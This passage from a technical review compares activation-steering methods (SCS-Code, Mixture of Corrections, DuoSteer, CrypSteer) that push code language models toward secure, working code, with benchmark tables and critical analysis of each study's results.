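| Mistral 7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 48.7 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 52.8 → 60.3 | 47.3 |
| Code Llama 7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 48.2 | 42.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 45.5 → 46.4 | 42.2 |

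All six secure-pass rates went up, though StarCoder2's gain of 0.9 points is within the margin of error. DeepSeek gained most, at 7.5 points.

The middle columns show that the gains have different sources. Llama 3.1 improved mostly because more of its programs worked. That share rose by 2.9 points, while the share of working programs that were secure hardly changed. With steering, fewer of Code Llama's programs worked, but a clearly higher share of the working ones were secure.

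Wendlinger and colleagues describe a pattern in which general-purpose models gain both security and functionality, while code models gain security but lose functionality. DeepSeek, a code model, doesn't fit this pattern, since its share of working programs rose more than any other model's. It also had the highest cosine similarity between the security and correctness vectors, so the two may have reinforced each other in that model. But cosine similarity doesn't predict the other models' results, since Code Llama had a higher value than Llama 3.1 and lost functionality, while Llama 3.1 gained it.

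A control experiment supports the claim that the direction itself matters. The team steered Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length as the security vector. The average secure-pass rate was 49.0%, about the same as without steering, compared with 52.9% for the security vector. A push of this size evidently does little damage by itself. At three times the strength, the security vector did do damage. The secure-pass rate fell slightly below its unsteered level, even though the analysers flagged fewer programs.

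Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that it is easier to steer a model towards vulnerable code than towards secure code, because subtracting the vector changed more answers to the two-choice questions than adding it. But if the model already chose the secure version most of the time, there were more answers to change in that direction. The results for generated code are mixed. Subtracting the vector lowered Mistral's secure-pass rate by 7.1 points, while adding it raised the rate by 4.5. For Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, subtracting the vector left the rate slightly higher than no steering. When the code was scored on security alone, whether or not it worked, subtracting the vector had the larger effect in four of the six models.

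### SCS-Code against other methods

Wendlinger and colleagues compared SCS-Code with three other ways to get safer code. The first, constrained decoding, comes from *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which also introduced the CodeGuard+ benchmark. A developer lists strings that a secure solution should contain or avoid, and the sampling procedure enforces these constraints as the model generates code. The second, SafeCoder, fine-tunes the model on secure and insecure code. The third is a comment at the top of the file that stresses security.

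The table gives secure-pass rates on CodeGuard+, in percent.

| Model | Other method | Neither | Other method alone | SCS-Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constrained decoding | 49.7 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Constrained decoding | 52.8 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Code Llama 7B | SafeCoder | 42.1 | 25.5 | 48.2 | 28.3 |
| Mistral 7B | SafeCoder | 44.2 | 49.0 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
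| Llama 3.1 8B | Comment | 49.7 | 46.2 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | Comment | 45.5 | 13.7 | 46.4 | 15.6 |

The figure for steered Mistral comes from the team's steering experiment. Their comparison table lists 42.2% instead, which is almost certainly a copying error because the whole row repeats the scores of unsteered Code Llama. With the experiment's figure, SCS-Code and SafeCoder are practically tied on Mistral.

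Constrained decoding beat SCS-Code by 6.3 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.1 points on DeepSeek. Constrained decoding has a large advantage because someone has already written down what a secure answer to each kind of task looks like. Adding SCS-Code to it improved the results by another 1.8 points on average, so the two methods seem to fix partly different failures.

SafeCoder and the comment did badly on some models because less of the code worked. Code Llama passed the functional tests 68.1% of the time by itself and 35.0% with SafeCoder. With the comment, StarCoder2 passed only 19.6% of the time and often wrote just more comments instead of code. The analysers found few problems in that output, so adding the comment gave the highest security rate of any method on StarCoder2, 81.7%.

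The second benchmark was CWEval, which covers five programming languages.

| Model | Other method | Neither | Other method alone | SCS-Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constrained decoding | 13.6 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Constrained decoding | 16.8 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | SafeCoder | 19.0 | 4.6 | 20.1 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SafeCoder | 17.0 | 12.1 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
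| Llama 3.1 8B | Comment | 13.6 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Comment | 16.8 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | Comment | 19.0 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Comment | 17.0 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 12.8 |

Here SCS-Code alone outperformed every other method used alone, including constrained decoding, whose hand-written rules probably suit the benchmark they came with. The gains were 1.1 to 3.3 points. These tests run the code, so they are harder to pass just by avoiding patterns that an analyser detects. However, about 80% of the steered programs still failed, and current flagship models do much better on this benchmark without steering.

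The comment did better than SCS-Code when the model had ten attempts at each task. With the comment, Code Llama produced at least one working and secure program on 51.0% of tasks, compared with 41.7% with SCS-Code and 38.9% with neither. Combining the two gave 55.6%. Most attempts with the comment failed, but the successful ones were spread across more tasks. This helps only if there is a way to identify a working and secure program among the ten.

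### When the methods intervene and what they need

| | Mixture of Corrections | SCS-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Roughly 50 to 150 programs per flaw | About 50 pairs in total |
| Vectors | One per flaw | One for all flaws |
| Layer | The last attention block worked best | A middle layer |
| Which tokens | New tokens where a probe detects a risk | All tokens, including the prompt |
| Strength | Fades as the output gets longer | Constant |
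| Extra work per token | Nine probes and any corrections | One vector addition |

The difference in timing matters most just before a flaw. In the SQL example from the start, SCS-Code is already steering the model when it chooses between the quotation mark and the placeholder, and has changed how the model processed everything before that point. Mixture of Corrections steers the model at that point only if the probe for SQL injection detects a risk in code that isn't vulnerable yet. If the probe reacts only after the quotation mark appears, the correction comes one token late, although the model could still clean the input afterward.

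Constant steering has the opposite weakness, because it also changes code that was fine. Code Llama produced fewer working programs, which may be an example of this. With Mixture of Corrections, a developer could in principle leave harmless code alone and correct only the flaws that matter for a project, but would need labelled programs for each flaw. The method can't correct a flaw that has no probe. The vector for Phi-1.5 is even more limited, since it covers only one flaw.

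The published results can't show which method is better, because the two teams tested different models and only Wendlinger and colleagues measured security and functionality on the same programs. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) later compared an SCS-Code direction with two others on cryptographic code, but did not include Mixture of Corrections.

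## Where in the model should one intervene, and what happens to working code?

The best-tested place to intervene so far is a few dozen attention heads, selected by switching heads off one at a time and measuring the effect. Steering these heads towards secure code made Llama 3.1 8B write far fewer vulnerable programs for some flaws, but it often broke code that would otherwise have worked. Adding a second vector, for correctness, recovered some or all of the loss on each of the four flaws where this happened. Hao Yan and Ziyu Yao describe the combined method, DuoSteer, in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. Other researchers prefer to steer at a middle layer or the last one, and much of the disagreement could come from how they searched for the best location.

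### Pairs from the model's own code

The attention step in each layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head selects information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 heads to choose from.

Yan and Yao took Python tasks from four existing collections and gave the model two versions of each, an ordinary request and one that also asked for a particular vulnerability. The model answered each version ten times, and CodeQL sorted the answers into safe and vulnerable. This produced 9,342 pairs of one safe and one vulnerable program, covering five types of vulnerability.

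| Flaw | What goes wrong | Pairs from the same request | Pairs from different requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A user reaches files outside the intended folder | 1,344 | 1,813 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A web page runs a script that a user typed in | 1,723 | 2,229 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | The program runs a user's text as code | 400 | 467 |
| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | The program doesn't check the identity of the server it connects to | 393 | 251 |
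| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Loading stored data can run commands hidden in it | 400 | 322 |

In 4,260 of the pairs, both programs answer the same ordinary request. Yan and Yao used only these pairs to build the probes and the security vectors, because a program written to be insecure on request might also differ in style. Each of the other 5,082 pairs matches a safe answer to the ordinary request with a vulnerable answer to the request for a flaw. They added these pairs for the knockout test described below, because the model seldom produced some flaws unless asked.

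A safe program in these pairs only had to pass CodeQL. It didn't have to work.

### Probing heads and switching them off

Yan and Yao averaged each program's activations over all its tokens, then trained a linear probe for every layer and every head. The best layer probes were right 71 to 87% of the time, depending on the flaw. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four of the flaws, but it was the last layer for certificate validation. Individual heads varied much more. For certificate validation, 960 of the 1,024 heads reached 65%, but none did for path traversal.

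To find out whether the model uses what a head carries, Yan and Yao set one head's output to zero and measured how the model's preference between the two programs in a pair changed. The model didn't write anything in this test. They fed it each finished program and recorded how probable it considered each token that came next:

```
margin = log-probability per token of the safe program
       − log-probability per token of the vulnerable program

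effect of a head = margin with the head at zero − normal margin
```

Suppose the safe program normally scores −0.50 per token and the vulnerable one −0.60, a margin of 0.10. Setting one attention head's output to zero changes the scores to −0.56 and −0.58, which reduces the margin to 0.02. The head's effect is this change in the margin, −0.08, so the head normally raises the safe program's score relative to the vulnerable one's.

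For each flaw, they ran this test on the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. A head's probe rank was practically unrelated to its knockout effect. The Spearman correlation between them, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was at most 0.072 in absolute value for any flaw. The head with the largest effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy, depending on the flaw.

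A signal that a probe can read from a head is not necessarily one that can be used to steer the model. The probes read an average over the whole program, including everything after the flaw. Once the model has written an unsafe call, a head that attends to it can carry a clear sign of the flaw on every later token, even if that head had no influence on the choice. Later layers may also make no use of what a head adds to the residual stream. Conversely, a probe could easily miss a head that changes the choice at one token of a 200-token program, because that token contributes only 1/200 of the average.

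The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because knockout effects can be positive or negative. If the most readable heads had large effects, but half favoured safe code and half vulnerable code, the correlation would still be close to zero. Where 960 heads all score above 65%, the order of the top 256 may also be mostly noise. A more direct test is to steer at both sets of heads and compare the code the model generates.

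### Steering towards security alone

The steering vector is again the mean activation on safe programs minus the mean on vulnerable ones, but now each head has its own:

```
z' = z + α v / σ
```

Here z is the head's output and σ is the usual spread of its activations, so that the same strength α can suit heads with large and small outputs. Yan and Yao steered in three places: the layer with the best probe, the heads with the best probes, and the heads that the knockout test ranked highest. They tested on SecCodePLT, a benchmark with 51 to 70 tasks for each of these flaws. CodeQL checked security, and GPT-4.1, told to ignore security, judged whether the code did what the task required.

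Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs followed by the percentage of correct ones.

| Flaw | No steering | Best layer | Heads with the best probes | Heads from the knockout test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 28.6 / 70.0 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 23.5 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
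| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 56.9 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 39.2 / 70.6 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

Intervening on the heads chosen by the knockout test lowered the vulnerability rate by 21 points on average, compared with 13 for the best layer and 9 for the heads with the best probes. This supports choosing heads by their effect. For unsafe deserialization, however, the heads with the best probes did almost as well, and correctness went up.

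The steering strengths in this comparison differ because each cell comes from the setting that best balanced security and correctness. For cross-site scripting, that was a strength of 1 at the heads with the best probes and 2 at the others. Steering more strongly at the heads with the best probes might have removed more vulnerabilities, but it would have reduced correctness further.

Steering the heads from the knockout test also reduced correctness the most. Correctness fell on four of the five flaws, by up to 18.6 points. On the code injection tasks, 5 of 51 programs were correct, down from 13 without steering.

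Yan and Yao suggest that the security vector disturbs nearby components that the model needs for correct code. The training pairs may be another cause. A function that should evaluate a formula typed in by the user is safe if it never evaluates anything, and it gives CodeQL nothing to flag. If the safe examples include many programs like this, the vector will point partly towards code that does less.

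Stronger steering tends to worsen the trade-off between security and working code. Lu and colleagues tested CrypSteer, their method for safer cryptographic code, on five models. They counted a program as structurally valid if it parsed or compiled and made the calls the task required. At the standard strength, security improved in all five models, but the share of valid programs fell by 2 to 3 points in four of them. At double the strength, validity fell further, and four models produced fewer programs that were both secure and valid than at the standard strength.

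The same problem can occur when researchers edit a model's weights. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and adding a multiple of it steers the model permanently. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) found that the best multiple varied by model and that larger multiples could lower the secure-pass rate.

### Adding a vector for correctness

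To build a correctness vector, Yan and Yao needed pairs of safe programs, one working and one broken. Their original samples contained too few safe programs that worked, so they generated more with security steering switched on and ended up with about 400 pairs per flaw. Both programs in each pair pass CodeQL, so the vector shouldn't contain much about security. Some of the broken programs presumably failed because of the steering, so the correctness vector may partly counteract damage that the security vector causes.

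A second knockout test, on these new pairs, picked out the heads for correctness. DuoSteer then adds both vectors during generation:

```
z' = z + α_s v_s / σ    at the security heads
z' = z + α_c v_c / σ    at the correctness heads
```

A head that belongs to both sets gets both vectors. Each vector has its own strength, so a researcher can steer more strongly toward security for one flaw and toward correctness for another.

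Yan and Yao repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, using 2,500 new pairs sampled from that model. The table gives percentages without steering and with DuoSteer.

| Flaw | Llama, vulnerable | Llama, correct | Qwen, vulnerable | Qwen, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 → 30.0 | 72.9 → 61.4 | 28.6 → 25.7 | 72.9 → 78.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 3.9 | 90.2 → 82.3 | 27.5 → 2.0 | 86.3 → 84.3 |
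| Code injection | 51.0 → 37.2 | 25.5 → 27.5 | 23.5 → 11.8 | 29.4 → 41.2 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 → 7.8 | 41.2 → 60.8 | 19.6 → 19.6 | 72.5 → 78.4 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 0.0 | 58.8 → 94.1 | 35.3 → 11.8 | 45.1 → 49.0 |

Steering worked best by far on unsafe deserialization in Llama, where CodeQL flagged none of the steered programs and correctness rose by 35 points. For cross-site scripting, steering eliminated nearly all of the flagged programs but lowered correctness by 8 points.

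Steering brought no useful gain on path traversal in Llama. The number of flagged programs fell from 23 to 21 out of 70, while correctness dropped by 11.5 points. For certificate validation, CodeQL flagged only 3 of the 51 unsteered programs, so there was little to fix. The gain was in correctness, and steering with the security vector alone had already produced the same figures.

SecCodePLT has unit tests for three of the flaws, and in Llama their results changed in the same direction as GPT-4.1's judgments for each flaw. The share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for unsafe deserialization and from 43.1% to 51.0% for code injection. It fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting.

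All of these figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. For unsafe deserialization, multiplying the share of correct programs by the share of unflagged ones gives DuoSteer a score of 94% with greedy decoding but only 40% with ordinary sampling. That is still well above the 10% for sampling without steering.

A simpler method is to build one vector from programs that are both safe and correct, minus programs that are neither. Yan and Yao also tried this. It did worse overall than DuoSteer on all five flaws and raised the vulnerability rate on three of them. At steering strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code.

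Yan and Yao conclude that security and correctness need separate vectors at separate heads. The case for separate heads is weaker than the case for separate vectors, because the two sets of heads overlapped most on the two flaws where DuoSteer gained most. They shared 10 of 32 heads for cross-site scripting and 25 of 64 for unsafe deserialization. Putting both vectors at the same heads, but keeping their strengths separate, would help test whether separate heads are needed. It would also be useful to test the correctness vector alone, since it might account for part of the drop in vulnerabilities. Yan and Yao report that random vectors and random heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they don't give the figures.

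The gains were mostly smaller on Qwen than on Llama, and unsafe deserialization improved far less. But path traversal improved slightly on both measures on Qwen, so the failure on Llama may depend on the model as well as the flaw.

### Why some flaws respond better than others

Yan and Yao think steering works best when the fixes for a flaw resemble one another. For unsafe deserialization, a typical fix swaps one call for another:

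```python
# vulnerable
settings = pickle.loads(data)

# safe
settings = json.loads(data)
```

`pickle` can run commands while it loads data, but `json` can't. Fixes for path traversal have less in common with each other. In the examples, one program skips anything that isn't a regular file when it unpacks an archive, another loads its templates only from a fixed folder, and a third stores product reviews in a database instead of in files.

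This would matter for a difference in means because it averages the differences between pairs. If three pairs all differ by (1, 0, 0), the average is (1, 0, 0). If they differ by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Steering with that second average pushes only a third as far towards each fix, and also pushes towards two others that the program may not need.

GPT-4.1 labelled the type of fix in every pair. For unsafe deserialization, 71% of the fixes replaced a dangerous call, and for cross-site scripting, 44% added a check. For path traversal and certificate validation, more than half of the fixes had no clear type. The security vector also had the least effect on these two flaws, although certificate validation had hardly any vulnerable programs to begin with. Code injection fits this pattern less well. Replacing a call was also its most common fix, at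 58%, but its vulnerability rate fell by only 18 points. Yan and Yao attribute this to the wider variety of replacements.

They also found that steering worked better for flaws where more of the pairs were moderate rewrites, with a Spearman correlation of −0.90 between that share and the change in the vulnerability rate. Their explanation is that a very small edit ties the vector to particular words, while a moderate rewrite captures something more general. But very small edits made up only 6 to 9% of the pairs for every flaw, while the share of complete rewrites varied from 22% to 50%. A complete rewrite differs from the original in many ways unrelated to security, and this noise is a simpler explanation. With only five flaws, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

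Their geometric explanation is less convincing. They measured the cosine between the security and correctness vectors at the heads from the knockout test, which averaged from −0.20 for path traversal to 0.15 for code injection. They argue that where the cosine is negative or near zero, the correctness vector adds a small push towards security. But where the cosine is negative, the correctness vector should push slightly away from security at any head that gets both vectors. Path traversal has the most negative average cosine, and DuoSteer didn't help there.

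### Middle layers, the last layer or scattered heads

| Study | Preferred site | How the team found it | Where they read the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Middle layers | Effect of steering on two-choice answers | The letter of the answer |
| Lu and colleagues | Middle layers | Probe accuracy on flaws or languages not used in training | Average over the program |
| Yu and colleagues | Last attention block | Probe loss and tests on generated code | Last token |
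| Dubovikov | Last three layers | Effect on scores for the next token | Last token of the prompt |
| Yan and Yao | Heads scattered over many layers | Effect of switching heads off | Average over the program |

The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. Lu and colleagues chose layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, while Yu and colleagues got their best results from the last block in the same model family.

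The position at which a team reads the activations probably matters more. Wendlinger and colleagues read them at the letter of the chosen answer. An early layer has had little chance to add information about the program that letter stands for, so a vector taken there can't contain much about security. They found that early layers barely respond to steering, but this may be due more to the vector than to the layers. When Melo and colleagues compared vulnerable and fixed programs directly, the security direction was almost the same from layer 3 to layer 23, with cosines of at least 0.988.

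Adding a vector at the last layer is also a different kind of intervention, because it acts directly on the scores for the next token. If U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into those scores, and one ignores a rescaling step, then

```
U (x + α v) = U x + α U v
```

The added term, α U v, doesn't depend on x, so it gives some tokens a fixed bonus and others a fixed penalty, whatever the program is doing at that point. The vector for Phi-1.5 may have worked this way. A vector added in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers, which combine it with the context, so its effect can vary from place to place. The change can also affect later tokens through attention.

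A fixed bonus is more useful when a separate mechanism controls when it is applied. Mixture of Corrections uses a probe for each flaw to do this, which may be why intervening at the last block worked well for Yu and colleagues. SCS-Code and CrypSteer add the same vector at every step, whatever the flaw, so they depend more on later layers to adapt it to the context.

Teams also differ in whether they look for a layer where they can read the security signal or one where they can change the output. *DeepGuard* found the clearest probe signal in the middle and upper layers, with a weaker one near the end. This result helps researchers decide where to build a probe, but it doesn't rule out steering at the end, where Sandoval thinks the pressure for well-formed output overrides the security signal. Lu and colleagues compared their vector with versions of SCS-Code and Sandoval's method at the layer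 they had chosen for CrypSteer. They acknowledge that the other two methods might have done better at different layers.

The best site may also depend on the flaw. In Yan and Yao's study, the best layer probe for certificate validation was at the last layer, while the best for unsafe deserialization was at layer 9. The size of the edit can't fully explain this difference, because the first flaw is often a single argument, `verify=False`, and the second is often a single call.

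Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so steering 32 heads spread over many layers amounts to adding a small vector at each of those layers. Some of the advantage over steering one layer could therefore come from intervening at several depths. That can't explain all of it, because the heads with the best probes could also span several layers, and steering them removed fewer vulnerabilities on average.

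## Is there one direction for security or a separate one for each flaw?

For cryptographic code, one shared direction works about as well as a separate direction for each flaw. In CrypSteer, Lu and colleagues steered each of five models with a single vector, and all five wrote more secure code. There is less evidence outside cryptography, where one shared vector seems to have no effect on some flaws.

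Most teams, including Yu and colleagues, Sandoval, and Yan and Yao, have built a separate vector for each kind of flaw because the fixes are so different. Swapping a string join for a placeholder has little in common with adding a length check. But for each new flaw, a researcher has to collect new pairs of programs and, with Yan and Yao's method, find the right attention heads again. Someone or something also has to choose which vector to use for a given task. A single vector for all flaws, as in SCS-Code, avoids this work, but it might not help much with any particular flaw.

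The two positions are compatible, because a model could represent each repair mostly in its own way while all the representations share a small component.

### Pairs that differ in one decision

Many cryptography mistakes have a precise, local fix, which makes them convenient for studying whether the directions for different flaws share a common part. Lu and colleagues chose ten of these mistakes.

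| Misuse | Insecure version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded encryption key | Fixed text | Random bytes |
| Weak encryption mode | ECB, which encrypts equal blocks identically | CBC, which doesn't |
| Predictable starting value for encryption | Constant | Random |
| Short RSA key | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Weak random numbers | General-purpose generator | Cryptographic generator |
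| Predictable salt (a value mixed into a password before hashing) | Constant | Random |
| Too few rounds when turning a password into a key | 100 | 100,000 |
| Hard-coded password | In the code | In an environment variable |
| Broken hash function | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
| Weak message authentication | HMAC-MD5 | HMAC-SHA-256 |

Five GPT models wrote 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, 300 for each combination of language and misuse. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote each program in a secure and an insecure version. For a hard-coded key in Python, the two versions differ like this:

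```python
# insecure
key = "correct-horse-battery-staple-123".encode("utf-8")
cipher = AESGCM(key)

# secure
key = secrets.token_bytes(32)
cipher = AESGCM(key)
```

Each pair comes in four layouts, for 48,000 pairs in total. The program creates the value either on the spot or in a helper function, and then either stores it in a variable or passes it straight to the call.

The repair vector of a pair is the difference between two averages:

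```
r = mean activation over the secure program
  − mean activation over the insecure program
```

The averages leave out the import lines at the top. Lu and colleagues then averaged the vectors from the four layouts to get one repair vector per original program. Layout made little difference in the one combination they show in detail, where the four vectors for the same program had an average cosine similarity of 0.988.

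### Mostly separate, with a small shared part

The repair vectors group by misuse much more than by language. Depending on the model, repairs of the same misuse in two different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for repairs of different misuses in the same language. The team also matched the average repair vector for each misuse in one language to the closest of the ten misuses in the other three languages. The match was correct in 38 to 40 of 40 cases per model, and all six errors across the five models involved weak random numbers.

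Some of this agreement may come from the words in the code. The fix for a broken hash replaces SHA-1 with SHA-256 in all four languages, so the vectors would be similar even if the model represented only the names of the algorithms.

These results seem to favour separate vectors, but there are also signs of a shared signal. The average cosine is 0.10 to 0.13, while two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The team also trained the probes it used to choose a layer with one misuse or one language left out. When tested on the part left out, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82 at the best layer.

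A small example shows why such weak alignment can still be useful. Suppose three repairs share their first coordinate, and each also has a larger coordinate of its own:

```
key repair   = (1, 3, 0, 0)
hash repair  = (1, 0, 3, 0)
salt repair  = (1, 0, 0, 3)

average      = (1, 1, 1, 1)
```

Any two of these repairs have a cosine of 1/10, about the same as in the real data, but each has a cosine of 0.63 with the average of all three. Averaging keeps the shared coordinate at 1 but shrinks each private coordinate from 3 to 1, because only one of the three repairs contributes to it. With ten repairs, each private coordinate would shrink to 0.3.

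The average also points slightly in the right direction for a flaw it doesn't include. If a fourth repair has the same first coordinate and a 3 in a new, fifth position, its cosine with the average of the first three is 0.16. Averaging ten repairs instead of three raises the cosine to 0.23. A researcher can make up for weak alignment by pushing harder, but this also pushes further along the private coordinates of other repairs. Experiments would have to test whether moving the shared coordinate changes what the model writes.

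### From repairs to one vector

Some repairs change the activations far more than others and would dominate a plain average. Among the 40 combinations of language and misuse, the largest average length of the repair vectors was 14 to 22 times the smallest, depending on the model. Suppose one repair is (20, 0) and another is (0, 1). Their average is (10, 0.5), which has a cosine of almost 1 with the first repair but only 0.05 with the second. Scaling both repairs to length 1 first gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. CrypSteer therefore starts by scaling every repair vector to length 1.

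The next step is a form of principal component analysis. If u_i is the scaled repair vector of program i, the first component is the direction v of length 1 that maximises

```
average of (u_i · v)²
```

Each later component does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. Because of the square, a component can score highly even if half of the repairs point one way along it and half point the other way, which would make it useless for steering. So Lu and colleagues take both directions of each of the first ten components and count how many of the ten misuses have repairs that point the right way on average. They keep the direction with the highest count and break ties using the worst-aligned misuse. They ended up with the first component in four models and the second in Qwen2.5 7B.

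To check the result, they built the direction from 70% of the programs and compared it with repairs from the other 30%. Between 89% and 98% of those repairs had a positive cosine with the direction. The average cosine was only 0.32 to 0.34, so most of a typical repair lies outside the shared direction.

### Steering with the shared direction

During generation, CrypSteer adds the same vector to the last token of the prompt and to every new token:

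```
x' = x + α σ v
```

σ is the overall spread of the program activations at the chosen layer, which lets the same strength α suit different models. Each model wrote 6,000 programs per setting, 30 for each of 200 prompts. A program counts as secure only if it makes the relevant cryptographic call and makes it safely, so a model gets no credit for writing nothing. A program counts as valid if it passes the structural check from the previous section. The team didn't run the programs, so the share that is both secure and valid is a looser measure than a secure-pass rate.

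The table gives percentages at the standard strength, α = 1. "Separate" means 40 vectors per model, one for each combination of language and misuse, with the matching one used for each prompt.

| Model | Secure, reversed | Secure, no steering | Secure, CrypSteer | Secure and valid, no steering | Secure and valid, separate | Secure and valid, CrypSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 57.2 |
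| CodeGemma 7B | 28.6 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 21.3 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50.4 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 50.8 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |

CrypSteer raised the share of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points and the share of programs that were both secure and valid by 2.3 to 9.7. The 2.3-point gain, on Qwen2.5-Coder, isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Doubling the steering strength lowered the share of secure and valid programs in four models.

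Reversing the vector made all five models write less secure code, with Llama falling from 62% secure to 33%. Part of Llama's drop could be general damage, since its share of valid programs also fell, from 73% to 54%. Damage can't explain the drop in Qwen2.5-Coder, where security fell by 14 points while validity rose by one. These results are better evidence for a security direction than Yu and colleagues had for their corrections on the 7B model, where adding and subtracting the vectors both raised the security score.

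CrypSteer's shared vector did at least slightly better than the separate vectors on all five models, but only its 4.9-point lead on Llama is clearly more than chance, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie is surprising, because the separate vectors had the advantage of being matched to the misuse in each prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest that pooling many kinds of repair filters out details of the surrounding code. But the comparison may also favour the shared vector. Lu's team chose each model's layer for how well probes transferred between misuses and languages, and Yan and Yao found that the best layer for a probe depends on the flaw, so separate vectors might do better if each were applied at its own layer.

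The details of CrypSteer's construction matter less than the pooling. Scaling the repairs to equal length before averaging raised the joint result by 0.6 to 2.9 points over a plain average. Using a principal component instead of the scaled average raised it by less than a point in four models and lowered it by a point in Qwen2.5 7B. These last differences are all within the margin of error, so someone trying this method could probably skip the component analysis.

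### Leaving out the target flaw

As a stricter test, Lu and colleagues steered the model on each misuse with a vector built only from the other nine. Security still rose by 3.9 to 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 to 15.0 for the vector built from all ten, and the joint result rose by 1.6 to 8.6 points. Leaving out the target language as well made little further difference.

So repairs of some misuses help with others, as in the toy example. It is less certain how far this extends, because several of the ten misuses are closely related. When the team left out broken hashes, they kept the pairs on message authentication, whose fix also switches the program to SHA-256. The fixes for keys, starting values and salts all replace a constant with a random value. Leaving out a whole group of related misuses at once would be a harder test. The team also kept the layer and the strength σ from the full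 dataset, which included the misuse they were testing.

### Hard-coded keys and passwords

The results for individual misuses include two kinds of hard-coded secret. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that were secure, then the percentage that were both secure and valid. "Own" is the separate vector for that misuse and language.

| Model | Keys, no steering | Keys, own | Keys, CrypSteer | Passwords, no steering | Passwords, own | Passwords, CrypSteer |
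|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 55.2 / 43.2 | 68.0 / 45.7 | 67.3 / 43.3 | 36.7 / 27.7 | 42.5 / 29.7 | 48.8 / 35.2 |
| CodeGemma | 17.5 / 7.7 | 29.8 / 15.8 | 25.0 / 13.2 | 24.5 / 13.2 | 30.5 / 12.0 | 31.3 / 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.2 / 24.8 | 39.5 / 29.8 | 43.8 / 32.5 | 14.0 / 9.5 | 24.2 / 13.0 | 19.8 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.0 / 47.3 | 60.2 / 51.0 | 57.8 / 45.8 | 22.8 / 13.3 | 27.8 / 19.0 | 25.5 / 14.3 |
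| DeepSeek | 46.2 / 41.8 | 56.5 / 51.0 | 53.7 / 47.3 | 25.3 / 24.2 | 48.3 / 45.7 | 43.2 / 39.8 |

Steering towards security reduced hard-coded secrets in every model. For keys, the gain from CrypSteer was 4 to 15 points, but on Llama almost none of it remained after the validity check, and on Qwen2.5-Coder the joint result fell slightly. For passwords, the gain was 3 to 18 points, but all five models still took the password from a safe source in fewer than half of their programs. Hard-coded passwords may be difficult to prevent because the model has to get a password from somewhere, and a fixed string is the easiest way to make a short program complete.

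The key-specific vector gave a better joint result than CrypSteer on four of the five models, while the password-specific vector did better on two and worse on three. A developer who mainly cares about keys therefore has some reason to build a vector just for them.

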